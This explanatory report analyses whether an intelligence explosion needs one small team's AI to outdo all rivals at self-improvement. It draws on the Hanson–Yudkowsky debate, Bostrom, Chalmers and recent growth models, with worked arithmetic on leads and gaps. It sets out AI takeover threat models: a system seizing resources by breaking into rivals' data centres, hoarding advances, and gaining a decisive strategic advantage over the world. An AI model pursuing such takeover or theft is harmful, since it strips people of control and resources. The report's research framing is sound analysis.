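# Does an intelligence explosion require one small team's AI to be far better than all others at improving itself?

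## The claim and the four beliefs it separates

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, and AI progress speeds up so much that years of advances arrive in months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the whole argument.

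Good's three sentences don't specify where the explosion happens. One laboratory might pull away from everybody else, or hundreds of firms might copy one another's methods and all speed up together. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people who worry about AI often shift from the second picture to the first without noticing. A *local explosion*, also known as "foom", happens inside one project, which starts small and ends more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In a 2017 blog post, Hanson argued that believing in a local explosion takes more than believing in very smart machines, or in a world that grows much faster because of them. One must also believe that a team that starts out small by world standards could soon be vastly better at improving its own AI than everyone else combined, including rival AI teams. That last belief is called Hanson's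 condition in this report. In a *general explosion*, many developers or the whole economy speed up, and no single project gets far ahead. Hanson's post applies the condition only to local explosions.

### What there is to improve

A *model* is the program at the core of a modern AI system. It consists of a huge set of numbers that computers adjust during a long process called *training*, until the program does useful work. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for a computation, here one for training or running a model. *Compute* means computing hardware and the amount of calculation it can do. *AI research* is the search for better models. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, uses compute to test it and keeps whatever helps.

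In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) sort the possible advances into hardware and software. Hardware advances raise the quality and quantity of compute. Software advances improve the data, algorithms, code and working processes of AI research. A developer can use an improved model in the next round of research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Most current discussion therefore concerns an explosion through software alone.

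*Self-improvement*, in this debate, means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with or without human help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes this process using two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of a unit of compute on those tasks. If efficiency doubles, the same data centre can in effect run twice as many automated researchers. But efficiency gains alone eventually stall, because the tasks that still need a human limit the pace of the research as a whole.

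AI already does some of the work of developing AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and his co-authors, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured these figures itself, and Chan and his co-authors judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that an explosion would need. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all of their technical work, so the loop, as far as it exists, runs in several companies at once.

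### Who argued, and when

Hanson's main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe. In late 2008 they argued in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. They debated again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did. The audience began at 45 to 40 in favour and ended at 33 to 32 against, with many more undecided. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky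 AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then built much of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on a local scenario, and Hanson replied the same year that Bostrom had assumed this scenario when he needed to argue for it. Hanson restated his objection in his book *The Age of Em*, and *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the passage. He restated it again in the 2017 post, where he also drew a conclusion about how much society should invest in AI safety.

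### The standard scenario

Hanson's 2017 post contains the fullest version of the story he doubts. It runs as follows.

1. A small team has one AI system. The resources and abilities of both are tiny on a global scale.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture and applies it, and performance improves greatly. By an "architectural" change Hanson means any discrete change with big consequences.
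3. The improved AI and its team can now find several related innovations quickly, and these raise performance further.
4. During this short period everyone else, other AI teams included, improves much less.
5. Once all the innovations are in place, the system outdoes the entire rest of the world together in at least one key task. The task might be theft, meaning taking resources from others while keeping its own safe. Or it might be innovation, meaning getting better at a wide range of mental tasks with a fixed stock of resources.
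6. The system uses that superiority to enlarge its resources until it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy, and in effect takes over.

All six steps together take hours to months, or days to months in the *Age of Em* version. Hanson also allows a variant of the middle steps in which nobody finds a string of innovations. Instead, the system grows past some natural threshold, or into some economy of scale, beyond which its abilities are far out of proportion to its size. The nearest real case he can offer is the first team to make an atomic bomb, which requires the large assumption that this team also had enough other resources to conquer the world with it.

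Yudkowsky's own account matches this one on the main points. At Jane Street he described his picture with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this picture, a programming team much like those of the time acquires some deep new insights, combines them with what other people have published, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He added, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs. He thought the purest form of the explosion would be an AI rewriting its own source code, but today's self-improvement looks more like a large staff of AI programmers working on the next model. This difference doesn't affect the steps, since none of them depends on how the system makes its improvements.

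Hanson's condition covers only improvement, but in his scenario a system can win by stealing better than the world can defend itself. A system that was average at research but exceptionally good at breaking into other people's computers would fit the scenario but might not meet the condition.

### The four beliefs

Hanson separates four things that a believer in the scenario has to accept.

**Machines will be very smart.** This belief requires that nothing permanently keeps machines below human ability at mental tasks, and that people keep developing them. It doesn't depend on when or how fast this happens, or on who owns the machines. Hanson has never disputed it. At Jane Street he said that he and Yudkowsky completely agreed that machines would eventually have most of the world's intelligence, because people can copy machines and make them run faster.

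**This will happen soon.** This belief depends on evidence about dates, and if that evidence fails, the other beliefs are unaffected. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Nobody did, but that doesn't weaken his argument about machines designing machines. Hanson has expected slower progress. In 2008 he agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and in 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Since then, the evidence has shifted more for this belief than for the other three. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

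**A world of smart machines will grow and innovate much faster.** This requires machines to do enough of the world's producing and inventing to raise its overall growth rate. The belief concerns total growth, however it is divided among firms or countries. Hanson accepts it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. His precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which sped up growth enormously. Edinburgh, one of the places where it began, gained some advantage from starting early but did not take over the world.

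**A team that starts small will become vastly better than everyone else together at improving its own AI.** This is Hanson's condition, and it is the only one of the four beliefs that makes a comparison. Suppose that research effort adds up, so that two equal teams make twice the progress of one. A team with 1% of the world's AI research effort must then get 99 times as much out of each unit of effort as the others do, just to match their combined progress. The factor is 999 for a team with 0.1% of the effort, but only 4 for a team with 20%. Real research does not add up so neatly, and the factors are lower if the other teams duplicate one another's work. Still, the argument depends heavily on the team starting small, because a team that started big could meet the condition much more easily.

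The team must also stay ahead for long enough. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that the advocates' scenario requires a very powerful set of undiscovered design innovations, which one team must be able to find first and keep secret from the others for long enough. The 2008 debate was mainly about whether such a set exists.

Advantages that every AI team shares do not help meet the condition. After the Jane Street debate, Hanson said that silicon is faster than neurons and that programmers can edit code more easily than brains, but that both facts help all the competing teams alike. He made the same argument about feedback in 2014. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, but the effect is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, the project gains little on the rest of the world. The argument does not depend on AI. Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary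 company, UberTool, that would use its own tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He asked his readers what would persuade them, as venture capitalists, that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success, and he thinks a small AI project with the same ambition should answer the same question.

### Holding three and rejecting the fourth

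A member of the Jane Street audience asked Hanson why a standard brain running twenty times faster would not lead to a local explosion. The question was about *emulations*, computer models of scanned human brains, which Hanson expected to arrive before hand-written AI. He answered that the outcome depends entirely on whether one team's emulations are twenty times more cost-effective than any other team's. If they are not, the result is a new economy with cheaper workers, more output and faster growth, in which no group has an advantage over another.

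In a hypothetical world, a hundred equal teams do all the AI research. Five years from now, every team acquires software that does a year's research in about 18 days, a twentyfold gain, and the machines they build soon surpass people at most mental tasks. Anyone who predicted smart machines, an early date and a great acceleration was right. There has been an intelligence explosion, but no team has pulled ahead, and each still does one hundredth of the world's research.

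If only one team has the software, it does 20 units of research while the other 99 teams do 99 between them, so its share of the world total rises from 1% to about 17%. Although it is far ahead of any single rival, the others together still do about five times as much research. To meet Hanson's condition, the team has to use this first gain to find more gains faster than the others can copy or rediscover what it already has.

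Hanson does not regard that as impossible. Earlier in the same debate he offered a case that "fits much more of his concerns", meaning Yudkowsky's. An emulation does not work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person, so one team might cross that sharp threshold a year before anyone else. If computing were cheap by then, that team could make a great many copies very fast. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive when the other technologies were ready.

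## Settle which kind of explosion is meant

If Hanson's condition is necessary, no explosion can happen without it. One coherent case in which AI progress explodes and no team pulls far ahead would disprove that for explosions in general. The hundred equal teams that all acquire the same software look like such a case, but they only count if they fit what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Some writers might have defined the term to require a dominant team.

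### What the definitions compare

Good compared machines only with people. His argument doesn't require a single winner, although his reference to "the first" ultraintelligent machine suggests one. It would be the same if a second laboratory finished its own machine a week later.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades again, unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always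 brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least some fixed amount, and enough of these steps lead to AI++.

Chalmers's premises would hold just as well if a different company built each machine in the series, using the previous company's machine as its designer. They require each machine to outdo the one before it, whoever owns it. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the article, again defines the explosion as a succession of ever more intelligent generations. By Chalmers's account, Hanson, one of the commentators, objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually take humanity just as far. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have been rising by three points a decade, which gives 90 points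 in 300 years, far short of the gap between a mouse and a human.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace alone, as years of AI progress in months or less. By that definition, Chalmers's timescale of decades is too slow, but the explosion need not end in superintelligence. They mention one actor's superiority only when discussing possible harms. They write that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that an explosion might change that. They also think the spread of capabilities to other actors could help preserve those checks. So they treat dominance as a possible result of an explosion. They concede that it's tricky to say precisely what would count as an explosion in practice, and leave that for future work.

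Only the local versions compare one project with its rivals. Hanson's version compares a once-small system with the rest of the world combined. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) sketches both a local and a global explosion. In its extremely local version, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is of little use to another. One AI begins to improve itself sustainably thanks to an algorithm nobody else has. A competitor seven days behind ends up so far back that the leader can shut it down. In the extremely global version, very many projects run similar systems, and selling an improvement is more profitable than hiding it. Each AI's improvements come mostly from the others. The AI economy as a whole earns high returns on improving itself, although "no single part of that economy can go FOOM by itself".

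Yudkowsky presented both as scenarios for an intelligence explosion. He insisted that faster economic growth alone doesn't count as one, but although he was the main defender of the local kind, he didn't make dominance part of the general meaning. The definition therefore doesn't require Hanson's condition, though an explosion might still require it in practice, for instance if AI improvements could only build on one another inside a single organisation.

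### When improvement sustains itself

Yudkowsky framed the question using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. Enrico Fermi calculated that the first man-made reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, would need about 57 layers of uranium bricks to reach that point, which no single brick could have reached alone. Yudkowsky asked whether *k* could exceed 1 for one AI that improves itself, or for a global population of AIs, and he left the mathematics open.

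Burtsev (2026) gives a version of that mathematics in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, first for one developer and then for several. He measures research capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Three quantities determine what happens after a small extra gain in capability.

- The *recursive gain*, a, is how strongly extra capability could raise the productivity of later AI research.
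- The *operational closure*, χ, is the fraction of that potential gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- The *frontier hardness*, σ, is how fast research loses productivity as capability rises, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

The reproduction number is R = χa/σ, the realized gain divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose one step in capability could make research 3% more productive, half of that gain survives the pipeline, and the same step makes the next improvement 1% harder to get. Then R is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5, and the realized gain more than offsets the added difficulty. If the step makes the next improvement 2% harder, R is 0.75 and the effect fades. Chalmers's example of how the proportionality thesis could fail works the same way. A 10% increase in intelligence yields only 5% in the next generation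 and 2.5% in the one after. Each gain is half the last, so the gains add up to less than 20%.

Burtsev derives the threshold by following a small extra gain ξ over time:

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

The negative term is the drag from harder research. The positive term is the help that the gain gives to later research. This help arrives after a delay τ, the time it takes to build an improvement into a better system. The factor v is the speed at which capability is already rising. Since v multiplies both terms, spending more money or adding more computers increases both in the same proportion, and R stays the same unless the extra resources also change the gain, the closure or the hardness. A developer can therefore make rapid progress that doesn't sustain itself, and a self-amplifying process can at first be too slow to notice.

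Because of the delay τ, the extra gain cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ a year, however quick the research. With a delay of half a year and R = 1.1, it takes at least 3.6 years to double. With R = 2, it can double every half-year. A delay also slowed the growth in Fermi's pile. Its k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because the pile depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. Yudkowsky points out that if the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

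So R above 1 is not enough for an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, though they regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion through software alone. Their measure of that acceleration, the *returns to research effort* r, is closely related to Burtsev's R. In their simple model, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ captures how much additional research labour helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. If capability is measured as the logarithm of A and the delay is ignored, then λ is Burtsev's realized gain, β is his hardness, and r equals R. The historical estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite measure research labour by the number of people who published in a whole field, so a value above 1 is evidence about the field and doesn't show that one developer could sustain the process alone.

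### Three developers who cannot do it alone

For several developers, Burtsev arranges the numbers in a table, the matrix K. Each diagonal entry is a developer's own reproduction number. Every other entry is how much a gain at one developer helps another's research, divided by how quickly research gets harder for the recipient. The network's reproduction number is the *spectral radius* of this matrix, the factor by which gains eventually multiply on each pass through the network. Burtsev shows, for the case without delays, that a network grows by itself when this factor exceeds 1, even if every developer's own number is below 1.

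If three equal developers each have an own gain of 0.7 and a transfer of 0.2 from each rival, each receives 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. For equal developers, this sum is also the network's number, so the network is above the threshold. If the transfer is only 0.1, the sum is 0.9 and gains fade. The table starts with a gain of 10 units at one developer in the first case and shows how much each round of research passes on to the next.

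| Round | Developer who went first | Each rival | All three | Advantage over each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.27 | 4.02 | 13.31 | 1.25 |

The total grows by 10% a round while the first developer's advantage halves. If that developer had cut itself off from the others, its 10 units would have led to 7, then 4.9, then 3.4. When developers are equal, an advantage grows only if a developer's own gain exceeds the transfer from a rival by more than 1, and here the difference is 0.5. Improvement therefore sustains itself even though no developer is superior at the start or becomes superior later.

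This one consistent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every self-amplifying process needs a dominant team. Even if developers who share this much count as one team, that team would contain the whole industry, so it would not be small on a global scale. A better objection is that the transfers are invented. A real rival may already have found the improvement, or may lack the equipment to use it, and then the transfer is worth less than the table assumes.

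Burtsev also ran complete simulations that follow developers from 2026 past artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. For AGI, he suggests a standard of broad competence across a specified set of tasks. He places AGI at 50% of the way to the limit of the current research approach and superintelligence at 80%. In the closed-laboratory scenario, the leading laboratory's own number is exactly 1.00, its two rivals' numbers are lower, and the three transfer little to one another. In the open network, all three developers start below 1 and transfers between them are strong. He added a scenario of global competition between blocs, which all start below 1. The blocs spend more but learn from one another slowly and unevenly.

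| Scenario | Research effort (reference = 1) | Delay | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The open network gets from one milestone to the next in less than half the time the closed laboratories need, despite less effort and a longer delay, so its advantage must come from the matrix. In Burtsev's baseline, where AI doesn't help AI research, the same progress takes 72 years. A year of progress at that baseline rate takes about two weeks in the open network and about a month in the closed laboratories. Both would count as explosions under Chan and colleagues' definition. Neither resembles Hanson's scenario of hours to months, and even the closed laboratories diverge only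 gradually.

Burtsev says that he chose the parameters for illustration and that no direct measurements establish the gain, the closure or the hardness, so these results are not a forecast. He set the baseline so that AGI arrives in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and then assumed that research gets steeply harder near the limit. That assumption produces the 72 years, and therefore much of the apparent speed-up. It also makes every burst of self-amplification temporary, because R drops below 1 near the limit unless a new kind of architecture or training moves the limit outward. The open network won because he gave it strong transfers, and whether real developers learn that much from one another would have to be measured.

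### Whether a local explosion needs the condition

Hanson's claim that one small team's AI must be far better than all others at improving itself covers only local explosions, so the counterexample does not refute it. The possibility of winning by theft, which his own scenario allows, is a stronger objection.

Suppose every developer's AI improves explosively at the same pace, but one becomes more powerful than the rest combined by breaking into their data centres. The stolen computers would let it do more research in total. But Hanson counts an AI as smarter when it does better with a fixed amount of resources, and by that measure it need not have improved more than the others. The condition is therefore too narrow if taken literally. A version that fits his scenario would require the team to become vastly better than everyone else at some mixture of improving its AI and taking resources.

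His other alternative is a natural threshold that favours larger systems. Suppose that abilities rise in step with the number of chips up to 10,000, and that every doubling after that multiplies them by ten. The first team past 10,000 could leap ahead without discovering anything. It would not need a string of innovations, but it would still have to use its new abilities to outdo the rest of the world, so the threshold is another way of meeting the condition. The first to cross is likely to be whoever can buy the most chips rather than a small team, and rivals with money can follow.

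### Better than whom, and when

Even for a team that wins purely through research, "vastly better than the rest of the world put together" can mean several things. Suppose there are ten equal developers, and one starts making improvements worth 5% a month while each of the other nine makes improvements worth 2%.

The leader is clearly better than each rival. If the nine rivals keep their results to themselves, each grows by 2% a month, so their combined capability also grows by 2% a month. On the simple assumption that capabilities add up, the leader overtakes all nine together after about 76 months. It only has to be somewhat better than each of them for that long. To overtake them in six months, it would have to gain about 44% a month on them. A team that began with a thousandth of the world's capability would have to more than triple relative to everyone else every month to meet the same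 deadline. Hanson's requirement that the team be "vastly" better therefore comes mostly from the small start and the short time.

If the nine pool their results, the same leader may not meet the condition. With no overlap between their discoveries, each of them gains about 18% a month, ignoring compounding, and the leader at 5% falls behind. If half of their discoveries are duplicates, each still gains 9%. If all nine keep finding the same things, pooling adds nothing and each gains only 2%. So whether a team meets the condition depends on how much its rivals share and how different their discoveries are, as well as on its own research record.

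Yudkowsky expected little sharing, partly because AI systems at the time were so different from one another. He compared this to human evolution, in which our ancestors pulled further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. But he granted that open-source chess programs had sped up progress by making algorithms easier to share. That evidence, and Hanson's argument that AI systems would become more alike, made him take the global scenario significantly more seriously.

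Nobody in this debate requires the winning team to be vastly better at the start. In Hanson's scenario, the team starts with tiny resources and becomes better later, while in Yudkowsky's, the eventual winner may start only a week ahead. A local explosion therefore remains possible even if today's developers are all roughly level. A large initial advantage would not guarantee one either, since in the three-developer example, one developer's exclusive gain had mostly disappeared after three rounds.

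If the team's AI has to be far better only by the end of the explosion, however, the condition adds very little. A system that has overtaken the rest of the world through its own research is by then better at research, more or less by definition. The condition is informative only if the team must pull ahead partway through, while its rivals are still close enough to copy it, pool their results or catch up.

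Hanson treats the belief that one team's AI will be far better than all others at improving itself as a separate belief, which needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky thinks it follows from a belief about how steeply the returns on AI self-improvement rise. In an extreme example, which he finds implausible, a simple trick yields superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. The runner-up is very unlikely to find the trick within those five seconds, so the first team wins, even if it was ordinary a minute earlier. If returns are steep enough, the explosion itself makes one team's AI superior, and no further reason is needed to think that any team is special. If returns are less steep, the leading team has to stay ahead for months while others learn from it, and Hanson's demand for separate evidence is fair.

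## Work out what a head start turns into

Nick Bostrom thought the speed of an explosion could by itself determine whether one project wins. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence a *takeoff*. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and none need get far ahead. A takeoff of months could go either way.

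To estimate how far apart rival projects usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The runner-up was about 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on launching a satellite, 1 on launching a person, 4 on the intercontinental missile and 60 on the missile with several separately aimed warheads. Although espionage and published information helped many of the laggards, the delays were still longer than a fast takeoff. Bostrom expected some delay to remain even if rivals watch each other closely, because a team that has bet on the worse of two approaches may need many months to switch.

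Even a takeoff that lasts a year can leave one winner. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the *crossover*, the point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at month 12, while the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, who get farther apart when the first one goes over the top and starts down.

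Hanson replied to Bostrom in 2014 on Overcoming Bias. His main objection was that feedback gives a project little advantage if it works nearly as well outside the project. He didn't think a project could get around this through secrecy, since a project that sells nothing gives up revenue it could have used to grow. Hanson also discussed Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, in which one project's line climbs past two flat lines marking the abilities of one person with today's tools and of all humanity. He took the flat lines to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve. That reading is doubtful, because Bostrom defined both lines by present-day abilities, so they would be flat however fast the world improved. But Hanson's main objection doesn't depend on the graph.

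By Bostrom's definition, most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. Katja Grace (2014) argued in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter, that this suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project during that period.

Bostrom and Hanson disagree about teams that benefit equally from feedback. Hanson expects them to stay roughly in step, while Bostrom thinks a small difference in starting time can grow into a large lead. A simple growth law shows when each is right.

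### Two equally good teams, three months apart

Many recent models of AI improving AI use the law

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, t is time, k is a constant and p is the *growth exponent*, which sets how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. Ord (2026) reviews these models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, using r instead of p. Growth is exponential when p = 1 and slower when p is below 1. When p is above 1, capability in the formula goes to infinity at a finite time, called a *vertical asymptote*.

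Suppose two teams have the same k and p, and neither learns from the other. The rival follows the same path as the leader, three months later. When the calculation starts, the leader has A = 1 and is growing at a rate of one sixth a month. Unless a sentence credits a named work, the figures from here on are this report's own arithmetic, using invented starting values.

The leader stays three months ahead, whatever p is. In three months the rival will be where the leader is now, so the gap between them (the leader's capability divided by the rival's) equals the factor by which the rival will grow in that time. The gap therefore widens when growth speeds up and narrows when growth slows down.

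At p = 1, the leader's capability is e^(t/6), and the gap stays at e^(3/6), or 1.65. At p = 0.5, the leader's capability is (1 + t/12)², and the gap falls from 1.78 at the start to 1.19 after two years.

At p = 1.5, dividing both sides of the law by A^1.5 and integrating gives a leader's capability of (12/x)², where x = 12 − t is the number of months left before the asymptote. The rival has x + 3 months left, so its capability is (12/(x + 3))². Dividing one by the other gives

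gap = (1 + 3/x)²

which is 1.56 with twelve months left, 4 with three months left and 16 with one.

| Months since the start | Gap at p = 0.5 | Gap at p = 1 | Gap at p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 11 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 16 |
| 24 | 1.19 | 1.65 | (past the asymptote) |

Hanson is right that equal feedback gives the leader no growing advantage if p is 1 or below, but not if p is above 1, because the same feedback then gives whoever is further along a higher growth rate. At p = 1.5, the leader starts out growing at 17% a month and the rival at 13%. Eleven months later, the leader is growing at 200% a month and the rival at 50%. The leader is now far better at self-improvement only because it started three months earlier.

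Hanson's condition compares the team with all its rivals combined, so suppose that the leader has nine rivals, each three months behind and each keeping its results to itself. At the start, the nine together add 4.6 times as much capability a month as the leader. The leader begins to add more than all of them combined 2.8 months before the asymptote, and has more capability than all of them combined 1.5 months before it. With 999 such rivals, the leader reaches the same two points about ten days and three days before the asymptote. In this model, a team that was one of a thousand near-equals a year earlier ends up meeting Hanson's condition. A team can therefore become far better at self-improvement because of its lead, without being far better at the start.

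The gap depends heavily on how far the exponent p is above 1. At p = 1.5, the gap is 16 by the time the leader has improved 144-fold. At p = 1.1, after the same improvement, the gap is only 2.2. Later estimates of the returns to research effort are relevant to the value of p, but if p were only a little above 1, a three-month lead alone would not bring anyone close to a local explosion.

Bostrom included a small model of his own, and it is instructive to put two projects into it. The rate of improvement is the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve, which he calls its *recalcitrance*. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work, growth is exponential, and so a three-month lead would give a constant gap. In his more dramatic case, recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence I rises. Constant outside effort c then doubles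 the system every 18 months. From the crossover on, the AI's own effort counts too:

dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the asymptote comes 18 months after the crossover. In effect, p has risen from 1 towards 2. If two such projects are three months apart, the gap between them is a factor of 1.12 until the leader reaches the crossover. It grows to 2.1 when the leader has three months left before the asymptote, and to 4.2 when it has one. Bostrom's intuition about the cyclists holds in this model, but it depends on his assumption that improvement keeps getting easier, which he offers only as an illustration.

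A gap can also grow without an exponent above 1. Suppose that growth is exponential and that each team begins to grow three times as fast once it reaches some level of automation. The leader speeds up first, so the gap widens until the other team speeds up too. It then settles at a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, up from 1.65. If growth becomes ten times as fast, the gap settles at a factor of about 148. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

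These ratios have a definite meaning only if A does. In the models that Ord reviews, A is usually computational efficiency, so a gap of 16 means that the leader can run sixteen times as many automated researchers on the same chips, not that its AI is sixteen times as clever. Ord points out that intelligence has no agreed scale, and that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard player rating, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. So a team with a large lead in efficiency might have only a modest lead in some ability that matters more.

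### Rivals who copy and rivals who pool

So far, we have assumed that nobody learns from anybody else. Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't get further ahead every year, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out.

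Suppose that every improvement reaches the rivals D months after the leader makes it. The lead then can't exceed D, because a rival who did no research would still be only D months behind. If D is one month and p is 1.5, the gap a month before the asymptote is at most 4, compared with 16 for a three-month lead. The gap still grows. To hold it at its initial 1.56, copying would have to speed up as fast as research does, with the delay shrinking from three months at the start to about a week when one month is left.

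In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of 3 years at 10 times the speed, or 0.3 years at 100 times, would be worth about 30 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. He thought that was probably enough for a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to dominate the world. He expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more frequent, because they would still depend on people inside companies and governments. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

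Kokotajlo also tried to show that the leader doesn't need to innovate faster than everyone else combined. In his toy model, each project decides whether to publish or hoard what it finds, and each has access to its own hoard plus everything public. If ten projects each find ten improvements a month, and nine of them publish eight while the tenth hoards all ten, the hoarder gains access to 82 new improvements a month and each of the others to 74. After a year the hoarder is about 1.3 months ahead of each rival, although it made only a tenth of the discoveries. A project can gain a lead this way without meeting Hanson's condition, but only as long as the others keep publishing to a project that shares nothing in return.

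Hoarding also has to be affordable, since it means losing revenue, as Hanson pointed out. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a parent company might cover a project's losses for about five years. He cited Google's DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. He conceded that England had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thought whole economies leak much more than AI projects do.

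He later changed his mind about much of this. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he still held that the lead a project needs, in months, shrinks as progress speeds up. But he had come to think that the lead it actually has shrinks too. If a leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the speed-up is nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

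This seems to contradict the two-team calculation, in which the lead stays at three months however fast progress becomes. The two cases differ in where the leader's progress comes from. Suppose a leader holds 30 private improvements and the field as a whole finds 10 a month, so the leader is three months ahead. If the field then speeds up tenfold, the same 30 improvements are worth about nine days, and the leader would need 300 to be three months ahead again. It could accumulate that many if it made most of its own progress and kept it private, because its own research has sped up too, but not if it depended mostly on what the field publishes. Grace's remark about the period before the crossover suggests that the leader would depend mostly on the field then, and make most of its own progress only later.

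Bostrom had a further reason to think that copying might fail just when it matters. Imitation usually helps laggards catch up, but one that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest advances because they belong to a platform it doesn't have. He added that an AI project might keep secrets better than a human organisation, since a machine has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. If he's right, D gets longer as the gap gets wider, and a modest lead can become secure. But rivals must first fall far enough behind for that to happen, and until then imitation still helps them catch up.

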